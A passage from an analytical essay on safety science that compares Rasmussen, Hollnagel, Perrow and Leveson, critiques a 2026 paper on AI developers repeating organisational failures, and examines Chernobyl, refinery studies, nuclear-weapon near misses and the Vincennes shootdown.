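Rasmussen concludes that if some extra precaution had removed the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would very likely have triggered it later. This goes further than his evidence. An alarm on the bridge would probably have saved the *Herald* that evening, and there is no proof that another accident would have followed. His cases are all disasters, so they leave out companies that drifted towards the edge, noticed and moved back. Commercial aviation became much safer during decades of fierce competition on price, which suggests that the pressure back from the edge can exceed the pressure towards it for a long time. The model also has no units, so a manager cannot use it to measure how near the edge is or how fast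 the work is moving towards it.

His advice, which follows from the model, is to make the edge visible and let people practise near it. This is more practical than the usual call for a better safety culture. He prefers it to wider margins alone, which may not help because people tend to use them up, as drivers may when they get better brakes. In the invented plant, a screen showing the spare time would have let the maintenance planner see that only twenty seconds were left.

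### Functional resonance

In Rasmussen's model the work moves in one direction, whereas Erik Hollnagel is more interested in how everyday variations in work can coincide. He criticised the Swiss cheese model for adding up causes along a line. People constantly adjust what they do to fit the time and materials they have, and this is usually why things go well. Occasionally, several adjustments reinforce one another and cause an accident. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, after the way small, well-timed pushes send a swing high.

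His Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) begins with a list of functions, the things that people and machines have to do for the work to succeed. The analyst describes each function by six aspects. Here they are for one function on the *Herald*, leaving the berth:

| Aspect | Leaving the berth |
|---|---|
| Input: what starts it | The end of loading |
| Output: what it produces | A ship under way |
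| Precondition: what must already be true | The bow doors are shut |
| Resource: what it needs | Engines, and a crew at their stations |
| Control: what regulates it | Standing orders, under which the captain took silence to mean that all was well |
| Time: what limits it | The sailing schedule |

Each function's output is an input, a precondition or some other aspect of another function, so the listed functions form a network. For example, "Shut the doors" produces the precondition for leaving the berth. The analyst then asks how each function varies on ordinary days, such as being done late or only roughly, and traces these variations through the network to see where they might combine.

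On the *Herald*, the crewman who should have shut the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer responsible for checking them left for the bridge before they were closed. The bow sat low because the crew had taken on ballast to bring the upper car deck down to Zeebrugge's ramp, and the bow wave rose as the captain increased speed. The sister ship had survived with her doors open, but on the *Herald* the low bow and the speed made open doors fatal.

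FRAM is good at drawing attention to such coincidences, and an analyst can use it on work that has never gone wrong. But a sleeping crewman is hard to describe as ordinary variation, and an investigator would lose nothing by calling it a failure. The resonance is also only a metaphor, because the method has no frequencies to match and no threshold to calculate. Two analysts may draw different networks of the same ship. When SINTEF added a chapter on resilience engineering, the school to which FRAM belongs, in 2010, it admitted that it could not yet give a coherent and easily understandable account of the approach.

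### Hazards that people already knew about

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that organisations cause these accidents. AUC is a common score for how well an AI model sorts one kind of case from another. The title echoes Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers. Kroll and colleagues argue that famous disasters were not freak results of unforeseeable interactions, because the hazards were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon" for social, political and economic reasons. They sort these reasons into six "unlearned lessons" and argue that AI developers are repeating each of these failures.

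| Lesson | An earlier case | The same pattern in AI |
|---|---|---|
| People misjudge risks | *Challenger* | Developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour output | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| The rush never ends | The submarine *Scorpion* | Companies speak of a race and ship test versions as finished products |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
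| Safe parts do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and guard models |
| Blame moves downwards | Air France flight 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame for the machine's errors |

Silicon Valley Bank is a clearer case of gradual drift than the submarine *Scorpion*. The bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that a rise in interest rates would sharply reduce the value of its bonds, and then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and failed in the run that followed. The Navy had cut safety work from the *Scorpion*'s overhaul before the submarine sank in 1968, but investigators never established why it sank.

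Some of their evidence on AI is just as specific. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise her. Kroll and colleagues argue that people who only watch a machine lose track of what it is doing, so the company had relied on a safeguard that was likely to fail. But another example fits their thesis badly. The developers of a program that selected patients for extra care used past spending as a measure of illness, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. The developers worried about bias but did not see that this choice would cause it. For the other patterns, the comparison often names a practice without showing how many companies follow it.

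They think encouraging people to speak up is not enough. Several engineers spoke up about *Challenger*, but nobody had agreed beforehand that their objection would stop the launch. On the carriers, a sailor's objection stopped the flying at once. Kroll and colleagues find something similar in how large technology companies keep their services running. A team sets an "error budget", the amount of failure it will tolerate, and may hold back new features once the service has used it up. Senior managers can still overrule the team, but doing so is awkward and requires a written review. In Rasmussen's terms, the company has made the edge visible and attached a consequence to crossing it.

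Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk from AI "as a disaster in itself", and from inventions that do not yet exist. They think such questions distract from how harm arises when models, companies, users and incentives act on one another. They name Yudkowsky among those who, in their view, wrongly treat AI as too novel for existing safety science. This is a good argument for studying companies, but it does not establish that the technology adds no danger of its own. A reactor that passes prompt criticality will surge however well the company running it treats its critics. Rasmussen put a hazardous process at the bottom of his diagram of society, and insisted that each kind of hazard needs its own analysis because each is controlled differently.

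### Why warnings look clear afterwards

A follower of Perrow can object, as Perrow did about Three Mile Island, that signals become warnings only in retrospect. Suppose a hundred plants each receive a hundred warnings a year, and in ten years one plant has a disaster that five of its warnings had pointed to. The investigators will find five ignored warnings and call the disaster preventable. But the plants received 100,000 warnings in that time, so a manager looking at any one of them had a one in 20,000 chance of seeing one that pointed to a disaster. Warnings can therefore precede almost every disaster even though very few of them lead to one.

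SINTEF raises the same difficulty about Turner, who noticed that organisations often focused on a "decoy" problem while the real one grew. If people can tell a decoy from a real danger only after the accident, the finding does not help anyone trying to prevent one. The objection also partly applies to Kroll and colleagues. They dismiss unforeseeable interactions as a misconception, yet their lesson about safe parts and unsafe systems depends on interactions that nobody foresaw. They also write that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system, which is hard to reconcile with hazards that people knew about and left alone.

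Still, some warnings stand out without hindsight. The Norwegian railways were breaking their own published policy on the Røros line. The ferry company had already had a ship sail with its doors open, and the remedy was an alarm on the bridge. When Silicon Valley Bank's own test gave a bad result, its staff changed the test. In each case someone could have seen beforehand that the organisation was failing its own standard or repeating an earlier mistake. *Challenger* is harder to judge. Damage to the rings breached the design from 1981 onwards, which was reason enough to redesign the joint, but the evidence the engineers presented about the cold on the evening before the launch was confusing.

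Perrow's followers are therefore right that counting ignored warnings proves little, and Kroll and colleagues are right that some organisations ignored warnings they had good reason to heed. Unlike their claims about *Challenger*, Kroll and colleagues put many of their claims about AI companies on record before any comparable disaster, so hindsight cannot have made these warnings look clearer than they are. Some of them may turn out to be wrong.

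## Chernobyl: faulty design or faulty operation

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. That September, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The group mainly blamed the operators, relying on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna. It shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. INSAG-7 also reprinted a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, which is the source of most of the times and power levels given here.

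### A reactor that speeds up when it boils

Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water flows up through more than 1,600 tubes of uranium fuel set in a stack of graphite. The graphite slows the neutrons and the water mostly absorbs them, so the multiplication factor k rises when the water boils. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and say that such a reactor has a positive void coefficient.

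The effect of boiling on k depended on what else in the core was absorbing neutrons. A new RBMK contained about 240 fixed absorbers, and with these in place boiling slightly lowered k. As the fuel aged, operators removed the absorbers to get more energy from it. By April 1986 Unit 4 had only one left. In an RBMK at that stage, turning all the water to steam could raise k by four or five times the amount needed to go from steady running to prompt criticality, the point at which the chain reaction can sustain itself without delayed neutrons. The design documents nevertheless gave the void coefficient as negative, meaning that more steam would lower k.

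At full power the reactor was stable because hotter fuel lowers k, and this effect outweighed that of the steam. Below about a fifth of full power the steam effect was stronger, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. The reactor was therefore least stable at very low power. Shteynberg's commission found no calculations of the void coefficient below half power, and before the accident no rule stopped operators from running the reactor in that range.

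The operators controlled the reactor with 211 rods, most of which entered from above. A typical rod had an absorbing section with graphite hanging below it. The graphite kept water out of the space that a raised rod left behind, which made the rod more effective. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water underneath. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, k rose near the bottom of the core while the absorbing section was only starting to enter at the top. INSAG calls this a "positive scram" (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

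The shutdown worked if many rods were already partly inserted, because their absorbing sections took effect at once, but if nearly all of them started from the top, it increased reactivity for several seconds. The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to go all the way in because the water in their narrow channels resisted them.

### From the delayed test to the explosion

The accident happened during a test of a safety measure. If the station lost its outside power supply, its cooling pumps would need electricity until the diesel generators started. The designers had proposed generating it with the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam is cut off. Engineers at Chernobyl had tried the idea in 1982, 1984 and 1985, and planned to try again as Unit 4 shut down for maintenance.

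The reactor's heat output and rod margin show its condition during the shutdown. Its heat output at full power was 3,200 megawatts (MW). The rod margin, which Soviet engineers called the operating reactivity margin, is the number of fully inserted rods that would absorb as many neutrons as all the rods still in the core. The normal minimum was 26. The chief engineer could authorise less, but at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down.

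| Time | Heat output | Rod margin | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | 3,200 MW | 31 | Operators start to reduce power |
| 07:10 | 1,500 MW | 13.2 | Operators carry on below the limit |
| 14:00 | About half power | | Kiev's grid controller asks for a delay |
| 23:10 | About half power | 26 | Operators resume the reduction |
| 26 April, 00:28 | From 500 to 30 MW | | Power collapses |
| 01:22:30 | 200 MW | About 8 | Computer records the reactor's state |
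| 01:23:04 | 200 MW | | Test begins |
| 01:23:40 | About 200 MW | | An operator presses the shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Over 530 MW | | Power alarms |
| 01:23:49 | Unknown | | Alarm for a burst fuel channel |

The rod margin fell and recovered because of xenon. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. In a reactor at steady power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When the power drops, the iodine already present keeps decaying into xenon, but fewer neutrons are available to destroy it. The xenon builds up and lowers k, so the operators have to raise rods to keep the reaction going.

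The figures only partly support the popular accounts that blame the grid controller's delay for the xenon. The rod margin fell in the morning, after the first power reduction, but had mostly recovered by 23:10. The second reduction and the collapse in power at 00:28 did far more harm. The collapse happened while an operator was switching between automatic control systems. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency attributes it to operational error. INSAG did too in 1986 but later withdrew the charge, and Shteynberg's commission could not establish the cause.

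To bring the reactor's power back up, the operators raised more control rods. By about 01:00 they had reached 200 MW, well short of the 700 MW in the test plan, and they decided to go ahead at that level. They then started the last two of the eight main pumps. Water was now flowing quickly through a core that produced little heat, and little cool water was returning from the turbine, so the water entered the core only about 3 °C below boiling point. A small rise in power could therefore produce a lot of steam in the lower part of the core.

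This last step is disputed. In his Nuclear Engineering International article *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, Dyatlov (1995) denied that the high flow had made the water boil at the bottom of the core. Anatoly Dyatlov was the plant's deputy chief engineer and went to prison for his part in the accident. He had an obvious interest in clearing the crew, but he could still be right about the water.

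When the test began, four of the pumps slowed with the turbine, and over the next 35 seconds the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 per cent. This produced some extra steam, but the commission found no sign that the power had risen. It also could not determine why the operator pressed the shutdown button. The Soviet account of 1986 suggested that he had seen the power rising, while the commission thought nothing in the readings had required action.

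Nearly all the control rods started down from the top. Fuel in the lower part of the core overheated and burst several tubes around it. The space around the core could vent the steam from only two burst tubes at once, so the pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover. The rising cover tore the remaining tubes and jammed the rods about halfway down, and the water throughout the core flashed to steam. Two explosions, two or three seconds apart, destroyed the core and the roof.

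### How each weakness fed the next

Chernobyl had all four features that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Steam caused the self-amplification. The margin was narrow because boiling away a quarter of the water could push k past prompt criticality. Even before that point, the reaction could grow too fast for an 18-second shutdown to stop it. Xenon, the nearly boiling water and the graphite on the rods were complications.

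Xenon contributed indirectly, by leading the operators to raise the control rods, which weakened three protections. With fewer absorbers in the core, steam had a stronger effect on k. The absorbing sections of the rods were too far away to help quickly, and the graphite was positioned so that lowering the rods would first raise k. In reliability engineering this is called a common-cause failure, because the same rods controlled the reactor, held down its void coefficient and stopped it in an emergency.

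Running the reactor at low power made it more dangerous, although it seemed cautious. At full power, much of the water in an RBMK has already boiled, so less is left to turn to steam. At 200 MW there was hardly any steam, so almost all of the void effect was still to come.

When the operator finally pressed the button, he set off the complication that nobody in the control room knew about. Later research showed that with a rod margin of seven, inserting the rods raised k on balance for the first eight seconds. The alarm for a burst fuel channel came nine seconds after he pressed the button. If the power was 200 MW at the start and passed 530 MW within three seconds, its e-folding time had fallen to about three seconds, compared with nearly three minutes in Fermi's pile.

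The details of the surge remain uncertain. A second group of Soviet experts built three computer models of it, and their estimates of the peak ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting power. None of the models reproduced the alarms that came three seconds after the button was pressed. Some other disturbance, perhaps in the pumps, may have contributed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's sequence of events omits the graphite and attributes the surge to the loss of cooling water. INSAG thought the rods were probably decisive but did not insist on it, because it considered a defect that could have destroyed the reactor unacceptable whether or not it did.

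### What INSAG learned after 1986

The Soviet delegation brought to Vienna the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986). It gave the prime cause as "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules". INSAG found this plausible and did not look for alternatives. It later went through the charges again:

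| What the operators did | INSAG-1, 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 MW | Forbidden | No such rule existed, though one should have |
| Left too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation, but the operators did not know the main danger |
| Turned off the emergency cooling | A violation | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines | It would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor |
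| Ran all eight pumps | Unsatisfactory | Not forbidden, though some pumps exceeded their flow limits |

The blocked automatic shutdown is the most surprising of these. If the operators had left it working, it would have dropped the same rods as the shutdown button did, but 36 seconds earlier, as soon as the turbine stopped.

Soviet engineers had known about the rods' effect for more than two years. In late 1983 they measured it while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to Shteynberg's commission, they also found it that winter when they started up Chernobyl Unit 4. In December the Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific supervisor, warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown after a cut in power might raise k and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief design organisation told all the RBMK plants that it would limit how many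 rods operators could raise completely. It never imposed the limit, and apparently people forgot about it. Many believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

An earlier warning had come from Leningrad in 1975, when an RBMK's core was damaged and the reactor released radioactivity. It too had been running with a rod margin well below 15. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel tube, and the operators at Chernobyl never learned what had really happened. In 1976 a commission recommended work on a faster emergency shutdown system, but the plants did not get one before 1986.

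The operators had a rule about the rod margin, but their instructions described it as a way to keep the power evenly spread through the core. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The control room had no dial for it. A computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin, and that night the computer kept restarting. The crew probably did not know the value when they began the test.

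The design was also faulty by the standards of the time. The commission listed nine articles of the Soviet nuclear safety regulations that the design violated, including requirements for a fast automatic shutdown and for proof that a reactor with positive feedback was safe. The designers had not declared the violations, and the regulators had approved the design.

Soviet experts could have disclosed some of this in Vienna. Five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, who headed the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety, wrote to his director that the core's design had caused it, not the operators' actions. He then wrote to the country's leaders. At two meetings in June, a council chaired by that director blamed the accident solely on staff errors. INSAG has since said that its first report would have been different if the Soviet experts had disclosed how the rods behaved.

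INSAG-7 still called some of the crew's actions "most ill judged", above all the decision to change the test plan on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one intended. It added that raising nearly all the rods would have left any reactor without a quick shutdown, even if the rods had been properly designed. This criticism is fair, because an operator can see that an absorber held above the core will take time to work without knowing about the graphite tips.

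### Four readings of the same accident

Yudkowsky and Soares's reactor model is most useful for explaining the final seconds of the accident, and less useful for the two years before. Their slogan that understanding prevents disaster fits Chernobyl awkwardly, because engineers at the Kurchatov Institute understood the danger well enough to describe it in writing, but the man at the controls had never heard of it. An independent reviewer with the power to refuse a licence could have forced the designers to act on what they knew, though Yudkowsky and Soares might dismiss such a reviewer as safety theater.

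Chernobyl had most of the features on Perrow's own list for complex systems: parts that serve several purposes, feedback loops, indirect readings and a process that people only partly understood. Perrow nevertheless denied that it was a system accident, the kind in which failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, because he thought people had made large and avoidable mistakes. There is plenty of evidence for those mistakes, but the operators did not anticipate the interaction. If the designers' knowledge disqualifies Chernobyl, then Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, should be disqualified too, because Michelson's report had described a similar accident beforehand.

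Leveson's approach handles this more easily because it does not depend on who foresaw what. The crew's process model was wrong, since they believed the button would always stop the reaction. Their feedback on the rod margin came too late to use. The rods and the button worked as designed. One of Leveson's standard questions is when giving a control action would be harmful. Few people would think to ask that about an emergency shutdown, and an analyst who did would still have needed the measurements from Ignalina to answer it.

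To organisational theorists, the years from 1975 to 1986 look like Turner's incubation period, in which people explain away one sign of danger after another. Rasmussen's drift towards the edge is visible in the design as well as the operation. The 1965 draft had absorbing sections 7 metres long, enough to cover the whole height of the core, and 68 rods reserved for emergencies. In the reactors the Soviet Union built, most of these sections were 5 metres long and only 21 or 24 rods were reserved for emergencies. The commission says that designers accepted the large void coefficient to burn fuel more economically, but it does not say that cost drove each step.

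Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl to illustrate that safe parts do not make a safe system. But the control rods had a known defect, so the accident is a better example of their broader claim about hazards that people knew about and did not address.

INSAG summarized the problem by saying that the Soviet nuclear industry lacked a "safety culture". It had coined the term in INSAG-1 and later applied it to designers and regulators as well as operators. The term covers everything that went wrong, so it does not identify which failure mattered most.

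### What would have prevented it

The commission thought the accident might not have happened if the operators had run the test at 700 MW as planned, but nobody had done the calculations.

The crew could also have abandoned the test once the power had collapsed, as INSAG thought they should have. But the commission suspected that from about 00:30 the emergency system could no longer have shut the reactor down without damaging the core, and it wanted further studies to confirm this. The instructions for an ordinary planned shutdown let the operator finish by pressing the same emergency button, so a crew that cancelled the test and followed those instructions might have caused the accident earlier.

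Keeping to the minimum rod margin would have helped, but perhaps only slightly. With a margin of 30 rods, the rods lowered k strongly from the start. With 15, the legal minimum, they lowered k in the first six seconds by less than the difference in k between steady running and prompt criticality.

The commission also described how the reactor could have reached much the same state with nobody breaking a rule. If it had been running at full power with a rod margin of 26, and a grid fault had made the automatic system cut power to 200 or 300 MW, xenon would have brought the margin below 15 within about an hour. The rules would then have required a shutdown, which could have set off the surge. A large break in the cooling pipes might have been just as destructive. Better operators could have prevented the accident that night, but the reactor would still have been at risk of these others.

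After the accident, Soviet engineers changed the remaining RBMKs. INSAG lists these measures on the strength of what Soviet authorities told it:

| Change | What it improved |
|---|---|
| Up to 90 fixed absorbers in each core, with fuel enriched to 2.4 per cent instead of 2 to make up for them | Self-amplification: steam raises k by less |
| Rod margin of 43 to 48 in normal running, with shutdown at 30 instead of 15 | Margin: more absorbing power is ready to act |
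| New rods without the column of water beneath the graphite | Complication: a shutdown no longer begins by raising k |
| Full insertion in 12 seconds instead of 18, and 24 extra rods that act within 2.5 seconds | Speed: the response is faster |
| Rod margin on display in the control room, no steady running below 700 MW, and two keys needed to bypass the emergency system | Operation: the crew can see the limit and cannot easily cross it |

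Most of these changes are to the reactors themselves. The commission took that as evidence against the official version, reasoning that nobody would rebuild a whole class of reactors because one crew broke the rules. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Even when people were at fault, engineers might prefer to change the reactor because they can rely on that change.

On the WWER, the Soviet Union's other main type of reactor, operators could raise the manual control rods completely without creating this danger. Psychologists found the Chernobyl staff typical of Soviet nuclear workers, so similar people could do the same thing on a WWER without harm. But several RBMKs with the same rods as Chernobyl's had run for years without exploding, so the design alone was not enough. The explosion also required something to bring the reactor into the state where the design was deadly, whether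 a crew or some rare fault.

The reactor's faulty design rules out the explanation given in 1986, that reckless operators destroyed a sound reactor. It does not settle whether technology or organisations were to blame, because the design stayed faulty when institutes, ministries and regulators failed to correct it. Nor does it support the view that such accidents are inevitable. The authorities announced the main technical remedies within six weeks of the explosion, and engineers had proposed several of them years before.

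The remedies can also lose their effect. INSAG warned that the richer fuel would keep the void coefficient down only if the plants did not use it to run each load of fuel for longer. Economizing in that way had made the coefficient so large before the accident.

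## Whether accidents can be prevented, and whether safeguards help

Perrow's followers and critics can both find support in a single accident such as Chernobyl, so a better test is to compare many similar plants. If Perrow is right, the more complex and tightly coupled ones should have more accidents. American oil refineries suit this test because there are dozens of them, and their owners must report accidental releases of hazardous substances above a set quantity.

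### Wolf's refineries

Frederick Wolf tried this in a doctoral thesis on 36 refineries that operated between 1992 and 1997, and in an article, *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). In the thesis, he treated a refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with many points where staff monitor or control quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. He estimated how many states each quantity could be in and multiplied these numbers to get the largest number of states the refinery could be in. He used this result as an index of complexity.

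Suppose a unit has three such points, and the flow, pressure and temperature at each point can be low, normal or high. With nine quantities, the unit has 3⁹, or 19,683, possible states. Two such units together have about 387 million.

Wolf classed refineries that ran continuously as tightly coupled and those that worked wholly or partly in batches as more loosely coupled, because operators can more easily delay a batch or change the order of the steps. Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases, fires and explosions.

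This supports Perrow, but the index is hard to separate from size because every extra pipe and instrument raises it. A refinery with twice as many pipes has roughly twice as many places to leak, so it would have more releases even if failures never interacted. To show that interactions matter, a researcher would have to find that releases rise faster than the number of pipes. The measure of coupling is also crude, since two continuous refineries get the same label even if one has far more storage tanks and spare staff.

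A release is also not necessarily a system accident. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) counted roughly 7,600 accidental chemical releases that refineries reported over a decade, and the refineries attributed about half of them to equipment failure. The Center suggested that deferred maintenance might be one reason, because refiners were scheduling fewer of the long shutdowns for overhauling a whole plant. Most of the equipment failures were probably component failure accidents, which Perrow's theory is not meant to predict. The mix may have been different in the 1990s, but any count of releases probably includes many ordinary leaks.

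*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) reported a relation between the financial resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases, in a sample of 70 American refineries over the years 1993–97. The relation was significant at p = .01, meaning that if there were no real relation, chance would produce one at least this strong in about one in a hundred such samples. Wolf suggested that managers under budget pressure may create tight coupling themselves, for instance by cutting slack that the process could have kept.

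The direction of cause is uncertain. A refinery short of money may put off repairs and leak more, but a refinery that keeps leaking also loses production and therefore money. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a study with the same sample size and years, surprisingly found no significant relation between releases and capital spending on health, environment and safety. Perhaps spare people and time help more than safety equipment does. Refineries may also spend most on safety after they have had trouble, which would hide any benefit.

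The same study found that injury rates were also related to resources. But injury rates are a poor guide to the danger of an explosion, because a company can reduce falls and cut fingers without making an explosion any less likely. In 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Johnson's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’* reports that investigators found BP had paid too little attention to process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. Trade associations nevertheless pointed to low injury rates as evidence that refineries were becoming safer.

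The B.P. U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, whose members included Leveson, began its report with "Process safety accidents can be prevented." Wolf's second study gives this view some support, although he presented it as a validation of Perrow. If managers tighten the coupling to save money, they can also loosen it, so the accidents that result from the tightening are not an unavoidable part of oil refining.

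### A lighting system with too many connections

Perrow also claims that people find it harder to understand what a complex system is doing. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, tested this at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. He worked on computerised mining machines, some of which had moved or started up unexpectedly. He had counted 11 computer-related mining incidents in the United States and 71 in Australia between 1995 and 2001.

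His experiment used a harmless simulated system that adjusts an office's lights to the daylight and to whether anyone is in the room. He drew the system's requirements as a network in which each arrow shows that one variable depends on another, and calculated 15 measures of complexity from it. One measure was the number of independent paths through the network, which is the number of arrows minus the number of variables, plus two. Four variables linked in a simple chain by three arrows have one path, while four variables linked by seven arrows have five.

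Thirty-two volunteers, most of them in technical jobs, did three tasks on a complex version of the system and on a simpler one. The order varied so that practice and tiredness would not favour either version. After each task they rated from 1 to 5 how predictable, observable and usable the system was. Sammarco discarded the answers of four people who had given almost nothing but top marks, which did not match what observers had seen. In one task, the median score for predictability was 2.4 for the complex version and 4.4 for the simpler one. Five of the 15 measures correlated with the ratings, and a count of independent paths had the strongest correlation.

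The experiment supports one step in Perrow's argument, because even people used to technical systems found the more connected version harder to predict. It cannot show how often such confusion ends in an accident, and Sammarco says that nobody can predict outcomes from his measures alone. He tested only one system, and everyone used the same six combinations of task and version, which are too few to establish which of the 15 measures matters most.

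### Near misses with nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) set normal accident theory against high reliability theory, using the history of American nuclear weapons. He took from each side what it would lead one to expect:

| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders can put safety first | Safety always competes with other goals |
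| Backups | Duplication makes a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | Duplication adds complexity and tempts people to take risks |
| Training | Drills and a shared culture prepare people for emergencies | Nobody can drill for an emergency that nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Organisations learn from their mistakes | Secrecy and fear of blame distort the record |

Sagan thought nuclear weapons were a hard test for Perrow's theory. The armed forces had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid an accidental war, conditions that should have favored high reliability theory. He looked mainly at the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and, contrary to his expectations, concluded that the evidence strongly supported Perrow.

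One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it signalled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

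The alarm was a safeguard against sabotage, and its faulty wiring mattered only because an animal climbed a fence during a crisis. This is the kind of interaction Perrow described. But Leveson and colleagues point out that readers can take Sagan's near misses as proof of either luck or robust defences. Which reading is right depends on how much protection remained. At Volk Field, an improvised dash by car kept the aircraft on the ground, which looks like luck. Even if they had taken off, though, several more things would have had to go wrong before anyone fired a nuclear weapon.

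Sagan also could not count the times the safeguards worked and left no record. The carrier researchers chose organisations because they were safe, while Sagan searched for close calls, so each method made its users' conclusion more likely. Sagan's evidence still shows that a disciplined, well-funded organisation can have dangerous interactions for years without knowing how many.

### What a good safety record can show

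Perrow calls system accidents inevitable but rare. Critics say that no evidence could contradict this claim, and Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, largely agree. They add that whether an event counts as a system accident depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If two airliners collide, an analyst who treats each aircraft as a system can say that an outside object hit it, while one who treats the whole airspace as the system can call the collision a system accident. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory because, even if it is a truism, society does not act as if it were true.

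But Perrow needs more than a truism. Almost any activity, including taking a bath, has some chance of causing a fatal accident, so that chance alone is not a reason to give up a technology. To decide whether to give one up, people need to know roughly how often it will fail and how much harm each failure will do. If somebody states a failure rate, evidence can show that it is wrong.

Commercial aviation provides a great deal of evidence. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. If a follower of Perrow had predicted at least one fatal system accident per million flights, the expected number that year would have been at least about 41. A total of seven would then be practically impossible, even if all seven were system accidents. The same record is compatible with a rate of one fatal system accident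 per ten million flights.

Nuclear weapons offer far less evidence. Leveson and colleagues wrote in 2009 that none had detonated accidentally in more than 60 years, and cited this as evidence against Perrow. But if the chance of an accidental detonation were 5 per cent a year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of having none in 60 years. The record therefore rules out only risks above about 5 per cent a year, and even a 1 per cent risk would be appalling.

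Even aviation's record refutes only a prediction about aviation. Perrow's followers can answer that engineers deliberately loosened aviation's coupling, and Leveson and colleagues describe how. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors that hardly interact, with limited, controlled handovers between them, and different kinds of aircraft use different parts of the sky. Perrow would be wrong on the point that matters for policy if engineers scored designs for complexity and coupling in advance, and the high-scoring designs had no more system accidents per hour of operation than low-scoring designs with similar hazards and management.

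Optimists also can't rely on aviation's record alone to recommend its methods elsewhere. Leveson and colleagues note that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, so people had plenty of time to learn how it could fail. Most companies keep changing their products and processes, and they have goals that compete with safety. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA gave its shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the space station.

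### Software that was dangerous before anyone used it

*Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of military software, argues that both theories miss an earlier cause of accidents. Researchers have mostly studied how the armed forces operate a system, but contractors and procurement officials make most of the choices that affect safety before the armed forces receive it. One study of military aviation mishaps estimated that 70 to 90 per cent of such choices are made at the concept stage.

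American military software developers have typically followed the waterfall model, in which they write the requirements, then design, build and test the software, finishing each stage before starting the next. The people who will use the software in combat try it near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. As a result, they may get confusing displays and known faults that nobody has fixed.

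In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s that the display should show this rate, to the point of screaming at his boss. The official report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

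Perrow's theory has some support here too. By one account, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then looked up the old number would have found a descending plane. The coupling was also tight, because the crew had only about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on the radar and the decision to fire. *Machine Failing* argues that the developers should still have foreseen the problem, or at least had the system alert operators when a number changed. That remedy is sensible, but it may look more obvious now than it did then.

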